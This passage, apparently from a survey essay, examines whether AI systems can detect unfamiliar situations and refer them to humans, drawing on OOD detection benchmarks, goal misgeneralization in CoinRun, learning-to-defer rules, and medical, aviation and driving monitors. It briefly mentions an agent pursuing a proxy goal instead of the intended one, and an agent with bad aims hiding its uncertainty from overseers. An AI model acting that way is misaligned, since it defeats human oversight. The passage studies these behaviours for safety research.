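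The tests also use a different mix of inputs from the one a working system would receive. Ren and colleagues, for example, tested on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose instead that 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and that a detector has CORE's average FPR@95 of 59.2%. It would accept 59 of the unfamiliar images and refer the other 41. It would also refer about 495 familiar images, so roughly one in 13 referred images would be unfamiliar.

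No one receives the referrals in these experiments. An unfamiliar image counts as a success once its score crosses the threshold, whether or not a person would have had time to look at it, noticed what was strange about it, or known the right answer. The results also don't account for the time someone would need to review the 495 familiar images.

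## Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar states

Researchers who study agents (systems that take a series of actions in an environment) simulate the referral as well as the detection. A helper answers the agent's request and the agent acts on the answer, so researchers can measure whether asking improved the outcome.

Plaut's 2026 research agenda, the source of the coffee robot and vase examples, contains the fullest argument for building agents that ask for help. He argues against the alternatives. Adding vases to the training data would solve the problem for vases, but some situations don't exist until after training ends. Better generalization can't settle what to do about the vase, because the training data don't determine the answer. Constant human supervision is impractical for many systems, and a person may react too slowly to stop an action. An AI supervisor could be faster, but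 it might also generalize wrongly.

The remaining option is an agent that notices when it is in an unfamiliar state and asks for help. The argument makes a convincing case that information about the vase has to come from outside the training data, but it doesn't show that the agent can tell when it needs that information. Plaut treats this as an open research question and notes that most work on detection has dealt with standard problems such as image classification, while far less has dealt with agents.

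He also says the proposal doesn't cover harms that were already present in training, or harms that arise only when several individually safe agents interact. He intends the method as part of training an agent that stays unsure of its true objective, not as a way to catch an agent with bad aims, which would probably hide its uncertainty. One objection is that agents may outnumber the people who could answer them. He replies that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision.

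### A guarantee for an agent with a mentor

Most learning algorithms with a mathematical guarantee try every kind of action and keep what works. Plaut gives a two-action example of how this can go wrong. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to none forever, and an agent that learns only by acting can't know which is which until it is too late to switch.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help. At each of T time steps, the agent receives an input x_t and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor demonstrates the action π^m(x_t), where π^m is the mentor's policy, a rule that assigns an action to every input. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability that action y on input x avoids catastrophe at step t, given that no catastrophe has happened before. Catastrophe here means any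 irreparable harm, including a serious medical error.

The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs. The agent's regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

R_T = Π_t μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, y_t).

Small risks matter because the payoffs multiply. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because in practice people observe whether an accident happened but not how likely it was.

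To use an answer on a new input, the agent needs some reason to think the two inputs call for similar treatment. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. For some fixed number L and any inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety from treating x the way the mentor would treat x′. The assumption is that this change is at most L times the distance between the two inputs. If L is 2 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's answer for x′ on x lowers safety by at most 2 percentage points.

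### The rule for when to ask

The agent starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the class the mentor's policy belongs to, and gives each a weight of 1. A small number ε sets how cautious it is. In slightly simplified form, each step then goes as follows:

1. With probability p = 1/√(εT), the agent asks the mentor whatever the input looks like. It then lowers the weight of every policy on the list that would have chosen a different action.
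2. If it didn't ask, it picks a policy from the list at random, favouring those with higher weights. That policy proposes an action.
3. Among the stored inputs for which the mentor chose this same action, the agent finds the nearest one and measures the distance to it.
4. If the distance is more than ε^(1/n), where n is the number of dimensions of the input, the agent asks and stores the input with the mentor's answer.
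5. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The distance in step 3 is a nearest-neighbour novelty score with k = 1, but unlike the scores described so far, it counts only stored cases with the same action. The agent can therefore ask the mentor about an input that is close to many stored cases, if the mentor took some other action in all of them.

The random questions keep the weights accurate, which limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. The distance check limits the damage from each departure. The agent acts alone only if the mentor chose the same action for an input within distance ε^(1/n) of the current one, so by local generalization the loss from a wrong action is at most Lε^(1/n).

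### Where the guarantee holds

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any agent whose rate of asking goes to zero has worst-case regret that goes to 1, meaning that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe the mentor would have avoided.

The proof uses two actions and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It divides this range into f equal sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. The correct action is perfectly safe, while the wrong one is safe only at the edges of the section. In the middle, the wrong action's payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f), the lowest value that local generalization allows.

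Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, with 10,000 sections. No wrong action carries a risk above 1 in 20,000, but the agent gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. It makes about 450,000 errors with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of reaching the end is about e^−11.25, or 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to reach it.

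To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's policy to belong to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. One option is a class with finite VC dimension, combined with inputs that don't concentrate on a small region, meaning that no region gets more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. The other is a class with finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition on the class but lets an adversary choose the inputs. Even the class of rules of the form "act if x is above some cut-off" fails the stricter condition.

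Regret and the rate of asking both go to zero when ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)). Regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, up to a constant, and the rate of asking shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(4n+2)) log T if the inputs stay within a fixed range. The proof first covers two actions, then extends to any finite number.

These exponents are very small when the input has many dimensions. The agent asks at random on a share p = T^(−1/(4n+2)) of steps, which gives the following figures.

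| Dimensions of the input | Random questions, as a share of a million steps | How much longer the run must be to halve that share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 64 times |
| 2 | 25% | 1,024 times |
| 5 | 53% | 4.2 million times |
| 10 | 72% | 4.4 trillion times |

The settings were chosen to make the proof work, and other values might do better on real problems. Still, if its inputs had even ten dimensions, the agent would take longer to become self-sufficient than any builder could wait. The agenda presents the mathematics as support for a general design, in which an agent mostly follows a standard algorithm and asks for help when a state is unfamiliar.

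Another paper, by Plaut, Juan Liévano-Karim, Zhu and Russell, extends the approach to environments where the agent's actions permanently change what it faces later. Plaut lists it on his website as under submission. Its guarantee is that average regret per step goes to zero, although total regret can keep growing.

All of these results measure the agent against its mentor. If the mentor's policy leads to catastrophe, an agent with zero regret is no safer than the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application.

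### What the distance has to measure

The guarantee depends on the quality of the distance in step 3. Plaut and colleagues point out that the inputs can be any encoding of the agent's situation, so two cases that look alike may lie far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or the value of L, but it must be able to compute the distances, and Plaut concedes in the agenda that perfect distances are unrealistic. He lists as an open question whether ordinary novelty detectors measure similarity in a suitable encoding.

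His example is a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would break the assumption. A better encoding would put the two spots far apart.

That reply saves the theorem, but it relies on knowledge the agent was supposed to get by asking. Someone can almost always satisfy local generalization by choosing an encoding that separates the cases that need different decisions, but they must already know which cases those are.

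Suppose the care home's assistant encodes requests by their wording, and the daughter's message about her mother's tablets is 0.05 away from a routine request for a reminder. Suppose also that treating her message as routine lowers the chance of avoiding serious harm by 0.2. Local generalization then requires L to be at least 4. To keep the loss from any single error below 0.001, the assistant would have to ask for help whenever the nearest stored case with the same action was more than 0.00025 away, which would send nearly every request to staff. With a looser threshold, it would treat her message as routine.

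Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable. If every departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for simple policy classes and well-spread inputs.

Plaut and Sarah Liaw have also studied an agent that has no mentor to ask but can abstain, which earns nothing and harms nobody. They measure a state's novelty by its distance from one fully familiar state. The agent tries acting in states close to that point, abstains in those too far away, and gradually learns where acting is better than abstaining. The proof assumes that rewards can't drop suddenly as distance grows. A state that looks familiar but has a terrible outcome would break this assumption, just as it breaks local generalization.

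### A coin in the wrong place

The video game CoinRun is a practical test because one small change to a level alters what the agent should do but leaves the rest of the screen almost unchanged. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent by trial and error so that it earns more reward. The character starts at the left of the level, avoids enemies and pits, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

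When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place, the agents still jumped and dodged well but generally ran past the coin to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. It can happen when an easier target, here the right-hand end, coincides with the real one throughout training.

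A second experiment resembles the vase example more closely. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then was placed in a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training was consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. A developer who foresees a change can therefore train for it with little extra effort, and asking for help is meant for changes that nobody foresaw.

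### Asking at the wrong moment

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the CoinRun agent ask for help from another agent, which had been trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever a trigger fired, the helper chose the next move, and then control returned to the first agent. They tested every trigger at a range of thresholds on 1,000 generated levels and compared how often the agent got the coin when it asked for help equally often.

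Five of the triggers used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as a low probability for its preferred move. Two others used Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from the centre of a tight cluster of familiar inputs. One scored the image on the screen and the other the agent's features. Trinh and colleagues set all the thresholds from familiar levels, as someone building a real system would have to.

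The agent collected more coins when it asked for help under uncertainty, even rarely, than when it never asked. But it mostly asked after it had run past the coin and reached the right-hand wall, where the coin had always been in training. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, whose position was the only thing about the level that had changed.

The uncertainty scores barely distinguished familiar levels from changed ones. A threshold that would make the agent ask for help on 20% of steps in familiar levels made it ask on close to 20% of steps in changed levels, and the rates were similarly close at other thresholds. A score that flags equal shares of familiar and unfamiliar inputs at every threshold has an AUROC of about 0.5. The rates were similar partly because many steps in a changed level are ordinary, with no coin in view.

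Deep SVDD clearly outperformed the uncertainty scores when it used the agent's features, but only barely when it used the image. Trinh and colleagues then tried a trigger that asks for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. It beat all the uncertainty scores by a wide margin and did about as well as Deep SVDD. They suspect that random requests work because some of them come early, before the agent has gone wrong. The feature version of Deep SVDD also asked for help throughout the level, but they found no connection between its requests and whether the coin was visible.

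### What the agent's features left out

To find out how much better a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the changed levels. At every step, each policy selected either the agent's move or the helper's. One took the screen image as input, and the other took only the agent's features.

The policy that saw the image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was on the screen and never when it wasn't. The policy that saw the features asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was on the screen and 13.4% when it wasn't. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the helper's choice of jump often led to a coin. Both policies did far better than every other trigger, and better than the helper playing alone.

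The image therefore contained the information a good trigger needed, but the agent's features may not have. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, because the agent never had to distinguish the coin from the place where it always appeared. The same failure occurs with dogs and cats in image classifiers. Two screens can be close together in such features even though the agent should jump in one and stop in the other, so a distance computed from these features can't satisfy local generalization with any useful value of L.

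The conclusion is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. A policy may ask for help near ledges because they are easier to use as a signal than a faint trace of the coin in the features. Training a small model to predict the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test.

The policy that received the image also isn't a detector that anyone could have built in advance, because it learned which change to look for from rewards in the changed levels.

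### Nineteen environments

One game with one kind of surprise is a narrow basis for judging novelty detectors. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, training and testing more than 2,600 policies for handing over control. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, contains 3 grid puzzles, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The new settings include larger mazes, harder game levels and blocks of different colours. CoinRun is one of the games, but the change illustrated for it is in difficulty, not the coin's position.

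Here the agent can yield control to an expert and take it back later. The score is the reward minus a penalty of αR̄ for each step the expert controls, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α ranges from 0 (no penalty) to 1. If an expert typically earns 10 points in 100 steps, R̄ is 0.1. With α at 0.5, an agent that uses 30 steps of help and earns 10 points scores 8.5. Danesh and colleagues average the score over α by taking the area under the curve of score against α.

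The agent can't practise with the expert beforehand, so Danesh and colleagues choose the threshold for asking for help by simulating the collaboration on the training tasks. A deliberately undertrained agent plays the novice, the fully trained agent plays the expert, and the builder keeps whichever threshold works best for the pair. This requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in the new setting. The researchers left out environments in which they couldn't create a suitable novice.

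No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with the probability chosen in rehearsal, again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Danesh and colleagues then looked for the weak point by replacing one part of each method at a time. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the new setting made little difference except in two games, including CoinRun. Replacing the trigger with policies trained on the new setting improved results substantially in 10 environments.

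They infer that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule. That may be right, but the better policies had also trained in the new setting with the real expert, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage came from a more flexible rule and how much from earlier exposure to the new setting. The policies trained in the new setting also did better in 15 of the 19 environments when they had access to the raw observations, which agrees with the CoinRun result.

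Confidence scores computed from the agent's logits take little compute and significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, which is the most practical finding for a builder. Danesh and colleagues advise that these scores are often enough when the change mainly affects how the agent behaves and not how its surroundings look. They would keep the more compute-intensive detectors for domains with a known mismatch between what the agent sees and what the task requires.

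The advice is hard to follow in the cases that matter most here, because builders who don't know what will change can't know which kind of change to expect. Ten out of 19 is also only just over half. Deep SVDD was the only novelty detector in the comparison, so we can't tell from the result how a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score would have done.

### Time as a trigger

Pavel Czempin, Trinh, Plaut and others revisited the moved-coin experiment in 2026. In the new version, once the agent asks for help, the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level. Plaut lists the paper as under submission and available on request, so the only public results are the summary and chart in his agenda.

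Two simple triggers did best. One asks when the agent's preferred action has a low probability. The other asks with a fixed probability q at each step, whatever is on the screen. Since the first question ends the agent's turn, this second trigger amounts to a rule about elapsed time: the chance that the agent has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t.

With q at 1%, the chance that the agent has called the mentor at least once is 39% after 50 steps and 87% after 200. An agent that finds the coin quickly will usually finish without help, while one that has been moving around for a long time will probably have called the mentor.

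Deep SVDD and an ensemble method did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than detectors normally have to find. He calls all the methods moderately successful at best. The average returns in his chart lie roughly between 8.2 and 9.6 out of 10, so the agent got the coin in most levels even without help, presumably often by running into it. This left limited room for any trigger to improve the returns.

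The uncertainty trigger did much better here than in the earlier experiment, where asking at random worked better. The rule change may explain this. An agent that asks for help at the right-hand wall is asking late, but a mentor who plays the rest of the level can still go back for the coin.

Elapsed time works as a trigger for a similar reason. Plaut says that running to the wall in CoinRun wastes time but does no other harm. He proposes a version in which the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal. Waiting to see whether a task is taking too long would then be a poor strategy, as it would be for a robot that breaks a vase in its first few seconds.

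### Trained experts and human ones

The helpers in these experiments differ from people in ways that make asking look more useful than it might be in a care home or a hospital. For the video games, researchers trained the expert on the setting that was unfamiliar to the agent, so it had the skills the agent lacked. It answered immediately, and the game paused until it did. In the 2024 CoinRun experiment, an agent that asked on 10% of the steps in a 100-step level would have interrupted its helper ten times, for a single move each time. Trinh and colleagues suggest longer handovers as future work because they would be more realistic.

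Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that simulated experts may not reproduce the variability and biases of human operators, and that the burden of a question can change with time and context. Simulated experts also don't become less attentive after many needless questions, as a human might. Plaut's proposal depends on the agent behaving cautiously until help arrives, but the agent in these games doesn't have to act safely while it waits.

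The games also had an agreed goal, which was for the character to get the coin, and the score recorded whether it did. A member of staff who received the daughter's message might have no better idea than the assistant whether it should imitate her father, and two colleagues might decide differently. No experiment in CoinRun or YRC-Bench has a helper who is unsure what the goal should be.

These differences weaken the positive finding more than the negative one. The helper was so well prepared that the improvement in results is only weak evidence about referral to humans. The failure of novelty scores to pick the right moment to ask is stronger evidence, because a slower or less reliable helper would not improve their timing.

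The success of random asking depends on the agent having many chances to ask and on the helper still being able to correct mistakes. A coffee robot that asks on a random 10% of its steps has a 10% chance of asking just before it knocks over the vase. A score that doesn't respond to the vase would do no better at that moment, and average performance on CoinRun wouldn't reveal the danger of either method.

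## Whether referring unfamiliar cases prevents mistakes in medicine and driving

In CoinRun, the game score shows whether asking for help worked. Decisions in medicine and driving can also be checked, because a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis and a map can show where a runway is. But most experiments in these fields use stored data, so nobody receives the referrals. These experiments can still show whether the cases a novelty score would refer are the ones the system gets wrong, and how the novelty score compares with a rule based on expected error.

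### Referring on expected error

The rival rule refers a case x when the system's expected error is greater than the person's expected error plus the cost of the person's time:

E[ℓ_M | x] > E[ℓ_H | x] + c.

Here ℓ_M is the loss from the system's answer, ℓ_H is the loss from the person's answer, and c is the added loss from asking the person. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the expected values of ℓ_M and ℓ_H are the probabilities that the system and the person are wrong. The rule gives the lowest average loss because each case goes to whoever has the lower expected loss, with c included for the person.

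In this invented example, a skin classifier can refer photographs to a doctor, whose time costs 0.02 per photograph.

| Photograph | Unfamiliar? | System's expected error | Doctor's expected error plus time | Novelty rule | Expected-error rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly harmless mole, new type of camera | Yes | 0.01 | 0.03 | Refer | Keep |
| Common type of lesion, borderline appearance | No | 0.30 | 0.12 | Keep | Refer |
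| Condition absent from the training data | Yes | 1.00 | 0.22 | Refer | Refer |

Suppose the system is right about the mole and wrong about the borderline lesion. Under the novelty rule, the doctor reviews the mole, and the mistake about the lesion goes uncorrected. The novelty rule's expected loss over the three photographs is 0.55, compared with 0.35 for the expected-error rule. The expected-error rule would also leave the system to decide on a photograph so blurred that the doctor and the system are equally likely to be wrong, since referring it would take up the doctor's time without making a mistake less likely.

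Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) survey methods of this kind, known as learning to defer, in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*. A program learns from past cases in which people also gave answers, and estimates whether the system or a person is more likely to be right about a new case. The person may have information that the system lacks, such as further test results. As with a novelty threshold, the builder can set the cut-off to suit how much time the staff have.

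Selective classification is a simpler approach that doesn't account for the person's errors. The system answers when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If it answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 2%. A builder can set a maximum risk and aim for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and aim for the lowest risk.

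The expected-error rule depends on error estimates that come from familiar cases. If the classifier estimates a 1% chance of error for the unknown condition, the rule leaves the decision to the AI. Novelty could therefore still be a useful warning that the estimate is unreliable. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish novelty rejection, which abstains on cases far from the training data, from ambiguity rejection, which abstains on cases near the boundary between two categories. They cite a medical example of novelty rejection in which the system makes no prediction for patients younger than those it trained on.

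### Comparing the two rules on stored images

Guérin and colleagues' simulation of a perfect OOD detector, described earlier, shows how many errors remain when a system refers every unfamiliar input and nothing else. The share of errors caught depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar. If a classifier gets 5% of 10,000 familiar images wrong and the test adds 10,000 images of new categories, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If the test adds only 100 images of new categories, it catches 100 of 600 errors, or 17%. Tests with many unfamiliar images therefore overstate the share of mistakes that OOD detection would prevent where such images are rare.

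Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or OOD inputs. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags anything outside them, was clearly the best at catching errors but not OOD inputs. Leaving out training images that the classifier got wrong raised the share of errors the detector caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision. Those images tend to be outliers, so including them makes the boxes too large.

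*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader comparison, also on stored images. It measures the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds. The table gives this as errors per 1,000 accepted answers for a vision transformer. Under new categories, every accepted image counts as an error, and the classifier's mistakes on familiar images are left out.

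| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, familiar | 14 | 21 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs with noise, blur and similar changes | 69 | 83 |
| New kinds of object within known CIFAR-100 groups | 70 | 158 |
| Tissue slides from hospitals outside the training data | 63 | 95 |
| New categories: CIFAR-10 photographs | 238 | 219 |
| New categories: house numbers | 456 | 470 |

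Softmax confidence was better on familiar images and on every change that left the categories the same. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD methods help mainly with new categories that look very different from the familiar ones. These results don't fully fit that conclusion, because Mahalanobis distance beat softmax on CIFAR-10, which is near OOD, and lost to it on house numbers, which are far OOD.

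They also found that a rounding error may have made softmax look worse in other work. In 32-bit arithmetic, many high probabilities round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. With 64-bit arithmetic, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.86 to 0.95.

Builders can combine a novelty score with a confidence score. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if it passes a threshold on each. On stored images, adding the novelty score helped considerably with far OOD inputs but only marginally with near ones. Their summary measure is calculated with the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test results, so two scores can never do worse than one on this measure. A builder who has to fix both thresholds in advance should expect a smaller gain.

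### Monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues made a more practical comparison with their aviation monitors, again using stored data and no pilots. A small object detector had to locate the runway in 2,212 synthetic landing images of 79 runways that were new to it. It made a mistake on about 20% of the images.

One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range. Another compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. A third checked for unusual values inside the network. The table converts Dario and colleagues' results to counts per 1,000 images, of which 202 contain an error.

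| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Errors as a share of rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 159 | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 41 | 150 | 21% |
| Signs of model failure | 40 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 24% |

The novelty monitor was hardly better than chance. It rejected 191 images, and rejecting 191 at random would catch about 39 errors on average. The failure monitor caught almost as many errors as the novelty monitor while rejecting fewer than half as many correct answers. Using all three monitors caught nearly half the errors, but a pilot would have lost the system's help on 41% of images. Dario and colleagues say that this would make the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

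The order reversed on deliberately damaged images. With the lightest level of added noise, the detector made a mistake on 32% of images. The novelty monitor caught nearly all of these errors, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. The failure monitor caught only about one error in eight, and errors were less common among the images it rejected than among all the images. A novelty score can therefore be good at detecting a faulty camera even if it is poor at predicting which ordinary images the system will get wrong.

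Both monitors were simple examples of their type. A Mahalanobis distance might do better than four image properties, though Dario and colleagues would class it as a failure monitor because it uses the network's own features. The results support their recommendation to check for damaged inputs first and likely errors second.

### Medical data

In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers for skin lesions, lung sounds and Parkinson's disease on stored data from new sources. Accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on 2,000 skin images from another collection, and from 78.5% to 2.1% on 336 lung recordings from a different stethoscope dataset.

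Novelty is a much better reason to refer the lung recordings than the skin images. A perfect novelty detector would refer all 2,000 skin images, although the AI got about 1,480 of them right and only about 520 wrong. It would also refer all 336 lung recordings, of which the AI got only about 7 right. That accuracy of 2.1% is far below what guessing among four labels would give, which suggests a systematic mismatch between the two sets of recordings. Someone would need to find and fix that mismatch, since sending recordings to doctors one at a time wouldn't remove it.

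Some unfamiliar inputs can be handled without a doctor. The skin classifier labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, and the Parkinson's classifier correctly classified only 10% of recordings in one set of everyday activities. Asking the user to take a new photograph, or to sit still and repeat the test, would take less effort than a referral.

According to Park and colleagues, existing detectors recognised the unfamiliar data with over 95% accuracy in most cases. The researchers turned the novelty score into a confidence score that users could read. In a user study, participants relied on results with high scores for medical decisions and disregarded those with low ones. This is evidence that people respond to such a score, but the score would prevent mistakes only if low scores fell mainly on wrong answers. A user who disregards a result also still needs a diagnosis from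 another source.

An unfamiliar object in an image can raise a classifier's softmax confidence. This can happen when a ruler appears in a photograph of a skin lesion and the network was trained on photographs without rulers, or when a breast ultrasound image has written annotations. Editing the ruler or annotation out of a copy of the image and comparing the two predictions shows how much the object changed the result. Scores based on features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, generally detect these objects better than softmax confidence does, but they are typically worse at separating correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. Choosing the detector with the higher AUROC for rulers could therefore mean referring fewer of the wrong diagnoses.

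A score designed for classification can rank scans in the wrong order when the task is predicting survival. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tests detectors on models that predict patients' survival from scans. For each period of time, these models output a logit for the risk of an event such as death. Changes in how hospitals acquire scans can raise the predicted risk and therefore the logits. A score that treats high logits as a sign of familiarity then ranks the changed scans as more familiar. For example, if a typical familiar scan has a logit of −4 and a changed one has −2, the score would refer the familiar scan first. These experiments also use stored scans.

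Google has worked on detecting skin conditions that were absent from a model's training data, which is the closest medical match to the situation that motivates referral. In *Ask a Techspert* (Conroy, 2022), the engineer Abhijit Guha Roy says that rare conditions may be common when taken together and can differ from known conditions far more subtly than a car differs from a cat. His team trained a model to recognise these near-OOD cases so that it could defer to experts instead of guessing. The interview explains the design but reports no sample size, detection rate or effect on diagnoses, so it isn't evidence that referral reduced errors.

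In content moderation, Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained its Perspective tool, which scores online comments for toxicity, to flag comments it was uncertain about. Ian Kivlichan of Jigsaw says that reviewing these first lets moderators correct more than 80% of the mistakes the tool might otherwise have made. The figure comes from research on the flagging method, although platforms were already using Perspective more than 600 million times a day. It also supports referring uncertain cases more than it supports referring unfamiliar ones. The gain is hard to judge without knowing what share of comments moderators had to review, because perfect moderators could correct about 80% of the mistakes by reviewing a random 80% of comments.

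### Handing over control of a vehicle

There is usually time for a doctor to review a medical image, but decisions about a moving vehicle must be made within seconds. In Hodge and colleagues' review, the system can respond immediately to an alert by asking a human operator to intervene or by switching to a safe fallback with reduced performance, such as slowing down or stopping. Some designs let a simpler safety controller take over when a short-range calculation shows that the vehicle could reach an unsafe state. Others ask an expert driver for feedback when the planner is uncertain.

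The review by Hodge and colleagues is about safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They want the requirements for a detector to be measurable, for instance a false-positive rate of X% at a true-positive rate of Y%, because nobody can test a requirement for "a robust OOD detector". Designers also have to show what happens after an alert, which affects the whole system because it needs a way to pass control to someone else in real time.

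High detection accuracy does not establish that a system is safe, since even 99% may be too low. A car that made ten decisions a second at that accuracy would make 360 wrong ones an hour, although many might be harmless or quickly corrected.

Different causes of failure also need different responses. A European car that encounters a Chinese road sign is outside the conditions its designers intended. If it fails on a rare European sign, the training data probably contained too few examples. If a sign is blurred, another camera image a moment later may be enough to resolve the problem. A single novelty score can't distinguish these causes, so Hodge and colleagues recommend several kinds of monitoring.

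The person also has to take over in time. The system must detect the problem and alert the person, who must then understand the situation and complete a manoeuvre before it is too late to avoid the hazard. Dario and colleagues' runway detector is meant to work from 3 nautical miles away down to 0.08. An aircraft approaching at 140 knots covers the first distance in 77 seconds and the second in 2. The same score could therefore justify a handover at the start of the approach but come too late to be useful at the end.

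The expected-error rule can take this into account if the person's expected loss depends on the time available, t. A fallback with expected loss ℓ_F adds a third option, so the system should choose the smallest of

E[ℓ_M | x], E[ℓ_H | x, t] + c, and E[ℓ_F | x].

Suppose a driver with ten seconds to react has a 2% chance of a serious error, but a driver with one second has a 40% chance. If the system has a 15% chance and stopping carries a 5% risk, the system should hand over control in the first case and stop in the second (ignoring the value of the driver's time). Stopping may be much riskier in a tunnel or on a fast road, and an aircraft can't stop at all. A novelty threshold doesn't account for any of these risks unless the builder adds them separately.

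A system can detect an unfamiliar situation more reliably from several images in a row than from one, but waiting for each extra image leaves the person less time to take over. A detection rate measured on stored images therefore isn't enough to predict how many accidents a handover system would prevent.

### The kind of mistake these studies count

These studies mostly count errors of diagnosis and perception. The expected-error rule and the earlier definition of error both require a correct answer to compare with the system's. Such an answer exists for a lesion's diagnosis or a runway's position, even if an expert may misjudge either.

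In the care home, a builder could use the rule for a request that the assistant misunderstands, since the resident knows what she meant. But the home has not decided what the right response is to the daughter's request to imitate her dead father, so it can't use its records to measure how often the assistant or the staff would get it wrong. A builder could score answers by agreement with the manager, but the system would then learn to predict the manager's opinion.

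Perspective comes closest to a question of value, because people disagree about which comments are toxic. Its score estimates how likely readers are to consider a comment toxic. A mistaken score is a wrong prediction about readers, and correcting it doesn't settle whether a platform should remove the comment.

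## Why an ethically new situation may not look new

The care home has no record of right answers to requests like the daughter's, so a novelty score would be high only if the message itself were unusual.

### The care-home cases under each score

Of the four requests, A asked for a late supper, in dialect. In B and C, the daughter asked the assistant to use her dead father's voice to get her mother to take her tablets. She asked in plain words in B and in dialect in C. D was a refusal of treatment, which is familiar but contested. A detector of ethical novelty should refer B and C and let A and D through, although staff may want to see D for other reasons. All the numbers in this example are invented.

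Suppose first that the system measures density, using a generative model of past requests that gives ordinary wording an average −log p of 3 per word and the dialect 5. Five of the 50 words in the daughter's message are surprising in context and score 8 each, so the message averages 3.5. With a threshold of 4, the system refers A and C and handles B itself. Lowering the threshold to 3.4 would catch her message, but also any request with a few odd words, such as the name of a new medicine.

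To refer B and C but not A, the model would need a description of each request that leaves out the wording and records what the person wants done, to whom and by what means. Even then, density measures only how rare a request is. The first time a visitor asks for the keys to the medicine cabinet, the request is rare, but the home's instructions already forbid handing them over.

A likelihood ratio handles case A better. If the main model and the background model assign the dialect equally low probability, the dialect cancels out of the ratio. But the background model is trained on damaged requests, so it predicts ordinary phrases less well than the main model does. The daughter's message consists mostly of such phrases, and each one raises the ratio, making the message look more familiar. Case B would be referred only if the background model captured everything about her request except the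 part that raises the value question. To build such a model, the builder would have to know which part that was.

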